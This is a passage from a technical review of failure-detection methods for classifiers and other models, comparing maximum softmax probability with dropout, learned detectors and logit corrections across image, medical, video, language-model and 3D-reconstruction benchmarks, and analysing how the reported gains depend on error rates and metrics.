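| SVHN, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 52.4 | 48.8 |

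A user who chose dropout for the transformer because it worked on convolutional networks would have had an AURC almost five times that of plain MSP on the shifted tissue images. AURC alone can't show whether dropout made the transformer less accurate or made it rank its predictions worse. Either way, choosing between MSP with and without dropout can matter more than choosing between MSP and ConfidNet, and treating the two versions of MSP as one baseline hides this.

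The Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP in every test on known classes. On closely related new classes, Jaeger and colleagues credit it with only one win, on classes held out from SVHN. However, in their results it also had the lowest AURC when a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on images from CIFAR-10, a pair they count as closely related. On unfamiliar animals in iWildCam, it was much worse than MSP, at 0.360 against 0.267.

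Mutual information measures how much the 50 dropout passes disagree. In theory, it should be high for new classes, where the model lacks knowledge, while other measures should be better for inherently ambiguous images. Jaeger and colleagues found no such pattern. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, mutual information had an AURC of 0.453, compared with 0.429 for plain MSP, which takes a single pass.

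### Medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker had independently reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2022, in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. They compared nine scores on six image collections: tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest radiographs, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. The scores included DOCTOR, the Trust Score, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, which train several networks separately and average their outputs. None consistently detected errors better than MSP.

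Ensembles are the hardest of these alternatives to evaluate, because they are usually more accurate than a single network and make different mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC and the false alarm rate at a fixed recall so that ensembles would not score better just for being more accurate, but these metrics can't correct for the different mistakes.

The data limit what the study can show in two ways. The retinal and chest radiograph tasks have only two classes, so DOCTOR must rank predictions exactly as MSP does if the classifier picks the more probable class. The ultrasound collection has only 780 images, and the researchers used a fifth of them for testing. Even at an error rate of 20%, the classifier would make only about 31 errors on the test images, too few to detect a small gain.

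A year later, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added distribution shifts. Some of their test images came from other hospitals, data sources or laboratory batches, and others showed types of lesion that the classifier had not seen. They chose each network's learning rate and weight decay by accuracy on validation data, so they did not tune the classifiers to favour any one detector. These are AURC values in thousandths, averaged over three runs. The Deep Gamblers column uses that method's training loss with dropout and the averaged MSP:

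| Test | MSP | Dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers loss | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 153 | 149 | 151 | 144 | 147 |
| Chest radiographs, new source | 231 | 221 | 228 | 244 | 235 |
| Skin lesions | 5.44 | 5.44 | 5.81 | 6.11 | 8.01 |
| Skin lesions, new types | 493 | 493 | 511 | 501 | 455 |
| Cell microscopy | 133 | 126 | 219 | 74.6 | 129 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 324 | 318 | 619 | 332 | 514 |
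| Lung nodules | 66.9 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 39.7 | 49.9 |
| Lung nodules, new types | 121 | 115 | 157 | 129 | 202 |

Dropout was the best method overall. It beat plain MSP in eight of the 13 tests, which included distorted images, tied in four and did worse in one. The four ties were all on skin lesions, and the scores matched to every printed digit, so dropout apparently had almost no effect on that network. ConfidNet beat MSP in five tests but nearly doubled the AURC on cell microscopy images from a new batch.

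The largest gains came from the Deep Gamblers loss on ordinary test images, where it cut AURC by more than 40% for cells and lung nodules. Both gains disappeared on new cell batches and new nodule types. DeVries and Taylor's score did best on new types of skin lesion, but its AURC of 0.455 means that almost half of the accepted predictions were wrong, averaged over all coverages. With two classes, that is little better than guessing, so no detector tested could have made the system usable.

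Bungert and colleagues also found that the best detector could differ between two shifts of the same kind. DeVries and Taylor's score beat all the others on skin images from one clinic but fell behind on images from another. On chest radiographs, dropout helped when the images became brighter and hurt when they became darker. So knowing that a classifier will move to a new hospital is not enough to choose a detector in advance.

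These results support the 2022 benchmark, but Bungert and Jaeger worked on both studies and used the same software. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) provides a further check on a task where a network labels every pixel and the detector gives the whole image one score. The Mahalanobis distance ranked lower there than in its original publication. The researchers explain that the earlier evaluation mainly measured how well the method recognised unfamiliar images.

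### Do heatmaps help at a new hospital?

Saliency maps are heatmaps showing which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. Hospitals might use them to flag possible errors, reasoning that a prediction based on the edge of a radiograph deserves less trust than one based on the lungs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether adding such a signal to the classifier's confidence improves error detection.

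They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on radiographs from a hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. They tested both on radiographs from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about findings such as fluid around the lungs. Every finding had its own decision threshold, so the simple baseline was the distance between the network's output and that threshold on the logit scale, which the researchers call the margin. If every threshold were one half, the margin would rank the decisions exactly as MSP does.

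To turn a heatmap into a number, they computed

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image covered by that region}}.$$

If 90% of the heat falls in a chest region that covers 60% of the image, $E$ is 1.5. Uniform heat gives 1.

The main analysis covered positive predictions, 47% to 66% of which were false alarms. For DenseNet-121 at the training hospital, $E$ had an AUROC of 0.484 for separating correct positives from false ones, slightly worse than chance, while the margin's AUROC was 0.646. In Hanoi, the AUROC was 0.618 for $E$ and 0.685 for the margin.

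The researchers then fitted two logistic models on half of the test patients from the training hospital. One used the margin and the difference between the network's outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image. The other used these two signals and $E$. Both models learned from the same labels, so the baseline had the same chance to adapt. The table shows how much AUROC changed when they added $E$:

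| Network | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

The 95% intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. Only the loss for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi is clearly different from zero. At the training hospital, concentrated heatmaps were slightly more common among errors than among correct predictions with the same confidence, so the model learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi they were more common among correct predictions, the opposite of what the model had learned.

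Chapagai and colleagues also refitted the models with labels from each new hospital. Refitting still brought no clear gain for positive predictions, but it improved detection of missed diagnoses at Stanford, raising AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16. They added this analysis after the planned ones and treat it as exploratory. A hospital with local labels could also use them to reset the decision thresholds, as the researchers recommend.

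The heatmaps failed because when a network confidently reports a finding that isn't there, it has usually responded to something in the chest that resembles it. The heatmap therefore highlights the right region for false alarms as well as for correct diagnoses.

### Training vision-language models to rank better

CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies a photograph by comparing it with a text description of each class and turning the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. It needs no training on those classes, but a few labelled images can improve it. Prompt learning changes only a few vectors in the text descriptions and leaves CLIP itself fixed.

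Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, kept MSP as the detector and changed how the prompts learn. They cut several random crops from each training image and treated the crop least similar to the correct description as an artificial hard case. A new loss pushed its features away from all class descriptions and towards extra "negative" prompts. Their baseline was CoOp, an ordinary prompt-learning method, which they trained for the same number of epochs. These are the results of MSP on ImageNet:

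| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 0.697 | 0.207 |
| CoOp, 1 image per class | 68.6% | 0.816 | 0.125 |
| CoOp, 16 images per class | 71.4% | 0.828 | 0.104 |
| New method, 16 images per class | 72.0% | 0.831 | 0.101 |

Ordinary prompt learning with a single image per class raised AUROC by 0.119. With 16 images, the new losses raised it by a further 0.002, which is about the standard error of a single AUROC on a test of this size. More than half of the fall in AURC from CoOp to the new method came from higher accuracy, because the AURC of a perfect ranking, which depends only on accuracy, also fell from 0.0453 to 0.0435.

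The researchers' tests of the method's separate parts also give little support to the idea behind it. With four images per class, their baseline had an AUROC of 0.824. Adding the loss for the hard crops lowered it to 0.823, and a second loss that makes the negative prompts differ from one another raised it to 0.825. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, the full method gained between 0 and 0.012 over CoOp. The practical lesson is to adapt a vision-language model to the task with a few labelled images before looking for a better detector.

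### Combining video and motion

A multimodal classifier combines several kinds of input. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied networks that recognise human actions from video and from optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. They first compared scores on networks with ordinary training, where every score faces the same errors. The table gives AUROC:

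| Data set | MSP | DOCTOR | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.883 | 0.884 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| HAC | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.848 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.801 |

No score beat MSP by more than 0.004, and the raw-logit scores again did much worse on three of the four data sets. The pattern found in photographs therefore also holds for video.

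Liu and colleagues then proposed a new training method, ACR. They had noticed that in wrong predictions, the combined confidence $c$ was more often lower than the confidence from video alone, $c_1$, or from motion alone, $c_2$. ACR penalises such drops during training with

$$L = \tfrac12\bigl[\max(0,\,c_1-c)+\max(0,\,c_2-c)\bigr].$$

It also swaps parts of the video and motion features to make artificial conflicts and trains the network to be less confident about them. MSP remains the detector. On HMDB51, its AUROC rose from 0.883 to 0.920, and the network's accuracy from 86.2% to 87.2%. AUROC also improved on the other three data sets, by 0.017 to 0.028.

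The networks used the same encoders and training schedule, but ACR had three additional settings. The test sets were also small. On HAC, the reported percentages are consistent with 39 errors among 218 clips for the ordinary network and 33 for ACR. An AUROC of 0.893 based on 39 errors has a standard error of about 0.035, which is larger than the reported gain of 0.022.

A control experiment on HMDB51 suggests that the swapping isn't essential. Setting random features to zero instead gave an AUROC of 0.912, which keeps about four fifths of the total gain over ordinary training. Much of ACR's benefit may therefore come simply from making training harder, which a user could try without copying the full method.

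### Language models with several steps

A chatbot that writes free text gives probabilities for each next word or word fragment, not a single softmax over possible answers, so a detector must combine these probabilities into one score. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) tested one such score, self-certainty, against scorers trained on labelled answers. The answers came from a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model that solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answered series of questions about a text (CoQA).

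One trained scorer was a probe, a small model that reads the language model's internal activations. Another was a second copy of Llama trained to output a confidence score. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1-mini, a separate model, to judge the answers without special training. Each method scored either the whole response at once or every step separately. The table gives AUROC:

| Scorer | Trained on labelled answers | CoQA, whole | CoQA, steps | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, steps |
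|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | No | 0.523 | 0.849 | 0.649 | 0.395 |
| Activation probe | Yes | 0.792 | 0.919 | 0.608 | 0.750 |
| Trained Llama scorer | Yes | 0.689 | 0.952 | 0.843 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 0.548 | 0.665 | 0.880 | 0.670 |

The trained Llama scorer beat self-certainty in every column, by 0.10 to 0.51, and the probe beat it in three of the four. These gains are far larger than those in image classification, but Mavi and colleagues trained both scorers on labelled answers from the same tasks and did not train self-certainty at all. On the steps of GSM8K, self-certainty was worse than chance, so a simple fit on the same labels would have reversed its scores and raised its AUROC from 0.395 to 0.605. Fitting a small model to the word probabilities would have made a fairer comparison.

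Mavi and colleagues suggest that self-certainty failed on those steps because a calculator tool inserted its results into the model's answers and distorted the probabilities. If so, the baseline was no longer measuring the model's confidence in its own work. Even if self-certainty's score were reversed, the probe would lead by 0.145 on those steps, so the activations it used probably contained useful information that self-certainty lacked.

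### When the outputs measure something else

Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested their baseline more fairly in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*. VGGT is a network that reconstructs a 3D scene from photographs and estimates each camera's position. It gives a confidence value for every point it reconstructs but not for the camera positions. The researchers tested it on 903 difficult pairs of photographs and counted the estimated positions as a failure if they implied a typical error of more than 50 pixels, which happened for 35% of the pairs.

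They trained a linear probe on VGGT's internal features to predict these failures. As a baseline, they trained another classifier on everything that VGGT outputs, using the same cross-validation. Every test pair came from a category of scene that neither had seen in training. The table also includes $\pi^3$, a second reconstruction network:

| Signal | AUROC, VGGT | AUROC, $\pi^3$ |
|---|---|---|
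| The network's point confidence | 0.797 | 0.622 |
| Classifier trained on all outputs | 0.777 | 0.769 |
| Probe on internal features | 0.935 | 0.917 |

Here, equal training did not close the gap. Keeping only the half of the pairs with the highest VGGT confidence would leave a failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the half the probe rated most reliable. The layers that process each photograph separately gave the probe almost no useful information. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.93 over four of the middle layers that combine the two views, so the useful information seems to form when the network compares them.

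This is a regression problem, so the result doesn't show that probes beat MSP for classifiers. It does suggest that internal features are worth trying when a model has no output trained to give confidence in the result the user cares about. A softmax classifier's MSP is hard to beat because the classifier learns probabilities for the labels it predicts. VGGT learned confidence in individual points, but it has no output trained to show whether the cameras are in the right place.

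### Which gains have others repeated?

Averaging several passes through a convolutional network with dropout is the best-supported improvement over a single MSP reading. It beat the single reading in most tests in both benchmarks that involved Jaeger and Bungert. But Bernhardt and colleagues found no consistent advantage in their tests, and with transformers the method was unreliable under shift. Outside tests also support the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum logit for recognising unrelated new classes, but not for finding errors on known ones.

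Outside researchers have tested ConfidNet more than most learned detectors. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced its small AUROC gains on CIFAR, but neither they nor the two medical studies found a consistent advantage across data sets. DOCTOR has also continued to perform about as well as MSP in later tests, most recently on video.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, OpenMix, which trains the classifier on its training images blended with outside images, raised AUROC over ordinary training on three of four data sets, by 0.004 to 0.019, and lowered it by 0.018 on HAC. They were testing it as a rival to their own method, so they had no reason to favour it. The flat-minima method also beat ordinary training in a CIFAR comparison by Zeng and colleagues, raising AUROC from 0.928 to 0.948 on CIFAR-10. But Zhu and Cheng helped develop the method and co-wrote that paper, so this is not an independent replication.

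The gains reported for RED, Shin and Kim's CANARY, ACR and the new prompt-learning losses come from their developers' own tests. Other groups have had little time to check the evidence for CANARY and ACR, which dates only from 2026, but RED's first preprint appeared in October 2020.

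## Does the advantage grow or shrink as errors become fewer?

Qiu and Miikkulainen reported that RED gained more over MSP when the classifier was accurate and had few training errors. Shin and Kim reported that CANARY gained more when MSP ranked predictions poorly. Both findings can be true even if MSP ranks predictions best for accurate classifiers, because the findings concern different quantities and use different scores.

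### Four quantities behind "few errors"

| Quantity | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Errors available for training the detector | How much a learned detector can find out about the classifier's mistakes |
| Errors in the test set | How precisely a test can measure the detector's advantage |
| Error rate | How many flagged predictions are wrong, and therefore AP-Error |
| AUROC of MSP | How much room there is for a better ranking |

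A classifier with an error rate of 1% makes about 10 errors on 1,000 labelled examples and 10,000 on a million. In either case, its MSP may be good or bad at ranking errors below correct predictions.

If only the number of training errors falls, a learned detector's advantage over MSP should shrink, because the detector has fewer errors to learn from, while MSP doesn't use labelled errors and stays the same. If only the number of test errors falls, the true advantage doesn't change, but the measured one becomes less reliable. With ten test errors, even a paired comparison can easily miss an AUROC gain of 0.05. The better MSP already ranks errors, the less another detector can improve on it, and if MSP's AUROC is 0.99, no detector can add more than 0.01. The effect of the error rate depends on which score the researchers use.

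RED's finding relates its relative gain in AP-Error to training errors and accuracy across data sets that also differ in test set size and in the quality of MSP. The headroom law relates CANARY's gain in AUROC to MSP's AUROC on nine ImageNet networks, which have error rates between 14% and 20% on undistorted images. Each network made at least 7,000 errors on the 50,000 validation images, and these were available for choosing CANARY's single weight. The headroom law therefore can't show what happens with ten training errors or at an error rate of 0.1%.

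One of Shin and Kim's results does come from a single classifier whose error rate changed. On DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels, CANARY's gain grew steadily as the images became more distorted. But MSP also ranked predictions less well on the distorted images, with an average AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.874 on undistorted ones. Either the change in error rate or MSP's poorer ranking could explain the larger gain.

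### How one improvement can look both large and small

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions and 10 of them are wrong. When the predictions are sorted from least to most confident, MSP puts the errors at ranks 20, 40 and so on up to 200, while a new detector puts them at ranks 10, 20 and so on up to 100. From the top of the list down to any error, one in 20 predictions is wrong with MSP and one in ten with the new detector, so AP-Error doubles from 5% to 10%.

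AUROC depends on how many correct predictions have lower confidence than each error. For the $k$-th error, this number is $19k$ with MSP and $9k$ with the new detector. There are 10 × 9,990 pairs of a wrong and a correct prediction, so the shares of pairs in the wrong order are

$$\frac{19\,(1+2+\dots+10)}{99{,}900} = 0.0105 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{9\,(1+2+\dots+10)}{99{,}900} = 0.0050.$$

AUROC rises only from about 0.990 to 0.995. A reviewer who wants to catch all ten errors has to check 100 predictions instead of 200. This halves the work, but the 100 checks avoided are only 1% of all predictions.

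The error rate alone can change how large this improvement looks. In the example, MSP has flagged 1.9% of the correct predictions by the time it reaches the last error, and the new detector has flagged 0.9%. Suppose these shares stay the same and the errors remain evenly spread, but errors become more common. At error rate $r$, AP-Error is then

$$\frac{r}{r+0.019\,(1-r)} \text{ for MSP} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r}{r+0.009\,(1-r)} \text{ for the new detector.}$$

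| Error rate | AP-Error, MSP | AP-Error, new detector | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 30% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2% |

The AUROC gain is about 0.005 in every row, but the relative gain in AP-Error falls from 100% to 2% as the error rate rises. RED's second chart, which plots relative gain against accuracy, would therefore tend to slope upwards even if accuracy had no effect on how well either detector ranks predictions. The absolute gain in AP-Error is instead largest at an error rate of 1%.

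A less accurate classifier shows how both findings can hold. Suppose its error rate is 20%. MSP flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions, while a new detector flags 82% of errors and 8% of correct predictions. Both detectors rank predictions randomly within the flagged and unflagged groups.

| Error rate | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, new detector | AP-Error, MSP | AP-Error, new detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
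| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The AUROC gain is four times as large where MSP is worse at ranking errors below correct predictions, as the headroom law predicts. The relative gain in AP-Error is 100% for the accurate classifier and 9% for the less accurate one. RED's charts show the same pattern.

The headroom law also appears in relative gains. CANARY lowered the average e-AURC under shift by 11% on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP ranked worst, and by 0.7% on the main ViT-B/16.

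### Do accurate classifiers have a better MSP?

The apparent conflict depends on the idea that MSP ranks predictions better when the classifier is more accurate. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested this on 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. The AUROC of MSP ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The rank correlation between this AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, the same as in their 2022 study of 484 models.

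This near-zero correlation combines strong relationships in opposite directions. These are the results for some of the larger families of networks:

| Family | Models | Rank correlation of accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, selected training methods | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |

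ViT and XCiT are transformers, and the other families are convolutional. A distilled network learns to imitate another network's outputs, and training XCiT this way reversed the relationship. Across all families, the correlations ranged from −0.96 for seven ResNeXt networks to 1.0 for nine versions of CLIP without further training. In families with only four models, a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve.

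EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer, and had a better AURC. But it had the lowest AUROC of all 523 models, and no confidence threshold could raise the accuracy of its accepted predictions above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half. A user who needs very few errors among accepted predictions should therefore prefer the less accurate ViT-B/32-SAM, unless EfficientNet-V2-XL can match it with a better confidence score.

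Accuracy and the AUROC of MSP were also unrelated across the nine ImageNet networks that Shin and Kim used for the headroom law in 2026, with a rank correlation of zero. ResNet-50 was the least accurate of the nine, but MSP had a higher AUROC on it than on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, which were about five points more accurate.

Accuracy and the AUROC of MSP are more likely to rise together when the task changes as well as the network. Galil and colleagues give an AUROC range of 0.92 to 0.94 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and is much easier than ImageNet. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found higher AUROCs on image tasks with fewer errors, although their film review results didn't fit this pattern. RED's charts compare different tasks, while the headroom law describes different networks on one task. In either case, a user can't infer a particular classifier's headroom from its accuracy and needs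 labelled validation data to measure it.

### How much headroom can the logits fill?

A low AUROC for MSP may mean that the logits lack information about errors, or only that MSP captures that information poorly. In the second case, a small correction to the logits could provide much of the gain without internal features or a second network.

Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature for each classifier on 5,000 images and tested it on the other 45,000. This improved the AUROC of most classifiers, especially those with a fitted temperature below 1. Kalita and Singh found almost no effect in their tests, which used far fewer classes.

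The number of classes may explain part of the difference. Suppose every other class has a logit 8 below the top one. With ten classes, the MSP is 0.997. With a thousand, the many tiny probabilities add up, and the MSP is only 0.75 even though no other class is close. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps and raises the thousand-class MSP to 0.9999. Temperature can therefore change the ranking much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

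Cattelan and Silva studied a different correction in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, also from 2023. They subtracted the average logit $\mu$ from each logit, then divided by the size of the resulting vector:

$$z' = \frac{z-\mu}{\tau\,\lVert z-\mu\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The confidence score is the largest entry of $z'$. The constant $\tau$ doesn't affect the ranking when this entry is used directly, so only $p$ has to be chosen. The researchers chose $p$ by AURC on labelled data that wasn't used to train the classifier.

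With $p=2$ and $\tau=1$, the correction gives these scores:

| Logits | MSP | Normalised maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Doubling the logits does not change the normalised score. MSP ranks the prediction in the middle row highest because its logits are large, while the normalised score ranks the one in the bottom row highest because neither of the other two logits is close to the largest. Normalising helps if the size of a network's logits is a poor indicator of whether its prediction is right, and hurts if the size is informative.

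With two classes, the correction removes all useful information. If the logits differ by $d$, subtracting their average leaves $d/2$ and $-d/2$, so the normalised maximum is

$$\frac{d/2}{2^{1/p}\,d/2} = 2^{-1/p}$$

for every prediction. The method therefore needs at least three classes.

Cattelan and Silva report considerable gains for most of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested. The correction lowered a version of AURC that adjusts for accuracy by up to 62%. Tuning needed no more than one labelled image per class, or 1,000 images in all. At an error rate of 15%, those images would include about 150 errors.

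The correction also worked for EfficientNet-V2-XL. With MSP, its error rate among accepted predictions never fell below 5% and rose at low coverage. After tuning, it could accept 55.3% of predictions with an error rate of 2%. ViT-B/32-SAM with MSP reached that error rate at only 36.2% coverage, so EfficientNet-V2-XL, the more accurate network, was now the better choice for this target too.

Cattelan and Silva conclude that, after tuning, accuracy almost entirely determines how well a classifier performs in selective classification. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation that Galil and colleagues found. Selective performance depends on both accuracy and ranking, and tuning removed most of the differences in ranking that accuracy could not predict.

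This matters for the headroom law because correcting the logits might also help the networks on which CANARY gained most. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other detectors, but not with logit normalisation or MSP with a fitted temperature. CANARY's gain on EfficientNet-B4 might therefore be smaller against a tuned baseline. A fair test would first tune the logits on the labelled images that CANARY uses to choose its weight, and then measure how much the feature distance adds.

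Dropout did not similarly improve how ImageNet networks ranked their predictions. Galil and colleagues averaged 30 random passes on each of 11 convolutional networks and used the entropy of the average as the score. AUROC fell on all 11, by 0.007 to 0.023, although accuracy hardly changed. Jaeger and colleagues had found gains for convolutional networks when they used the averaged MSP instead. The use of entropy may explain part of the drop, but Galil and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of averaging.

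### Why learned detectors accepted almost everything

A detector can learn very little even when it has thousands of classifier errors to train on. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, trained detectors on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Each detector was a copy of a vision transformer or a ResNet-50 with a new last layer, and it learned to predict whether the classifier had labelled an image correctly. The classifier stayed fixed.

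The researchers compared four training losses. These are the results on 50,000 validation images when both the classifier and the detector were vision transformers:

| Training loss | AUROC | Correct predictions accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.516 | 99.99% | 0.02% |
| Focal loss | 0.524 | 99.15% | 1.35% |
| True-class probability (ConfidNet's target) | 0.601 | 99.73% | 0.00% |
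| Steep slope loss | 0.737 | 87.52% | 38.27% |

Focal loss is a version of the log-loss that gives less weight to examples the network already handles well. The classifier was 83.9% accurate, so it made about 8,050 errors, and the detector trained with the ordinary log-loss caught about two of them. The zero for ConfidNet's target is partly a result of the threshold, because a detector with that target flagged a prediction as wrong only if its output was below 0.001, which is one divided by the number of classes.

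Luo and colleagues attribute these failures to the imbalance in the training data, where correct predictions greatly outnumber wrong ones, and to the variety of ImageNet, which makes wrong predictions hard to distinguish from correct ones. The imbalance explains why the detectors accepted so many predictions. A detector trained with the log-loss flags a prediction only if its estimated probability of error exceeds 50%, and few of an accurate classifier's predictions reach that level.

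But imbalance does not explain why the ranking was close to chance. In a further test, the researchers gave errors more weight in the log-loss:

| Weight of an error | AUROC | Correct predictions accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.516 | 99.99% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.521 | 97.86% | 2.98% |
| 10 | 0.515 | 46.04% | 55.52% |
| 15 | 0.508 | 5.06% | 94.52% |
| 20 | 0.515 | 0.26% | 99.52% |

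The weight determined how many predictions the detector flagged but hardly affected how it ranked them. At a weight of 10, the detector caught 56% of errors and wrongly flagged 54% of correct predictions, so a reviewer could have done almost as well by picking predictions at random.

The detector seems to have learned roughly how often the classifier is wrong, but not which predictions were more likely to be wrong. With weight $w$ on errors, an ideal detector flags a prediction when the prediction's chance of error exceeds $1/(1+w)$. This threshold is 17% at a weight of 5 and 6% at a weight of 15. Nearly all predictions changed from accepted to flagged between those weights, so the detector had apparently given almost every prediction a chance of error between 6% and 17%.

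A shortage of training errors is an unlikely cause, because even if the classifier had been wrong on only 1% of its training images, the detector would have had 12,000 errors to learn from. Short training is another possible cause, since the researchers trained the detectors for only one pass through the images, at a low learning rate they had tuned for the log-loss and focal loss.

### What the steep slope loss changed

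The remedy proposed by Luo and colleagues is a loss that pushes the detector's outputs for correct and wrong predictions in opposite directions. If $z$ is the detector's output, with higher values for more trustworthy predictions, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} e^{-\alpha^{+}u}-e^{-\alpha^{+}} & \text{for a correct prediction,}\\[2pt] e^{\alpha^{-}u}-e^{-\alpha^{-}} & \text{for a wrong one,}\end{cases} \qquad u=\frac{z}{1+|z|}.$$

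Since $u$ always lies between −1 and 1, the loss has an upper limit, unlike the log-loss. The settings $\alpha^{+}$ and $\alpha^{-}$ control how steeply it rises, and the researchers set them to 1 and 3 for the vision transformer. Fully trusting an error then gives a loss of about 20, while fully distrusting a correct prediction gives about 2.4, so the loss also gives errors more weight.

The resulting detector caught about 3,100 errors and wrongly flagged about 5,200 correct predictions. Its AUROC of 0.737 is clearly better than those of the other three losses, but the reason is uncertain. Luo and colleagues found that the steep slope loss had average gradients two to four times as large as the others. At the same learning rate, larger gradients mean larger steps, so the detector may have learned more during its single pass through the images. A published class-balanced weighting scheme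 also raised AUROC, to 0.656 with the log-loss and 0.695 with the focal loss, so the ranking could be improved without the steep slope loss.

The ImageNet comparison leaves out MSP, which the classifier already computes and which would probably have beaten the detectors tested. The best detector in the study was a vision transformer judging a ResNet-50. It had its own copy of the classifier's features and was trained on more than a million examples with a class-balanced version of the steep slope loss, and its AUROC was 0.758. Galil and colleagues found an AUROC of at least 0.77 for MSP on every one of their 523 ImageNet classifiers. Shin and Kim measured 0.865 and 0.878 for two versions of ViT-B/16, the architecture Luo and colleagues used, though with different training.

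On CIFAR-10, where the study did include MSP, the steep slope loss reached an AUROC of 0.922, against 0.915 for MSP and 0.921 for ConfidNet's target. The AP-Error values for ImageNet are not usable. All four steep slope detectors have an AP-Error below the error rate even though their AUROC is well above chance, which suggests that the researchers computed AP-Error with the ranking reversed.

A detector that learns correctness from scratch, like those in this study, falls towards an AUROC of 0.5 when it learns little. RED and CANARY start from MSP, so they rank predictions about as well as MSP does if the second signal adds nothing. This makes RED safer than most learned detectors when errors are few, but it gives no reason to expect a larger gain over MSP.

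### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out how the advantage depends on the number of labelled errors used to train the detector, researchers would need to vary that number and hold everything else fixed. They would freeze one trained classifier and use the same test set throughout, so that the error rate, the test errors and the AUROC of MSP stayed the same.

The closest evidence so far is that REL-U generally improved when Dadalto and colleagues gave it more labelled data for the same classifier. This suggests that the advantage shrinks as training errors become fewer. But they took the extra data out of the test set, and the number of correct examples changed along with the number of errors.

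A cleaner experiment could start with a classifier that has a 1% error rate and a pool of 100,000 labelled predictions, about 1,000 of them wrong. Researchers would train each detector on all 99,000 correct predictions and 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 of the errors, repeating the smaller draws many times because with one or ten errors the result depends heavily on which ones the detector gets. They would have to choose all settings without using the test set, which RED's developers apparently did not do.

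The test set would have to be large. If two detectors both have AUROCs near 0.90 and their estimates have a correlation of 0.9, about 1,400 test errors are enough to distinguish a gain of 0.005 from chance. A classifier with a 1% error rate would need about 140,000 labelled predictions to produce that many errors. A less accurate classifier would need fewer, but the result might not apply to accurate ones.

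Removing errors from the training data lowers both their number and their share, and the ImageNet detectors show that these are separate problems. A second series could therefore remove correct predictions in the same proportion, keeping errors at 1% of the data. If performance fell only in the first series, the imbalance would be the cause, and a different loss or weighting might help. If it fell equally in both, the detector would need more errors to train on.

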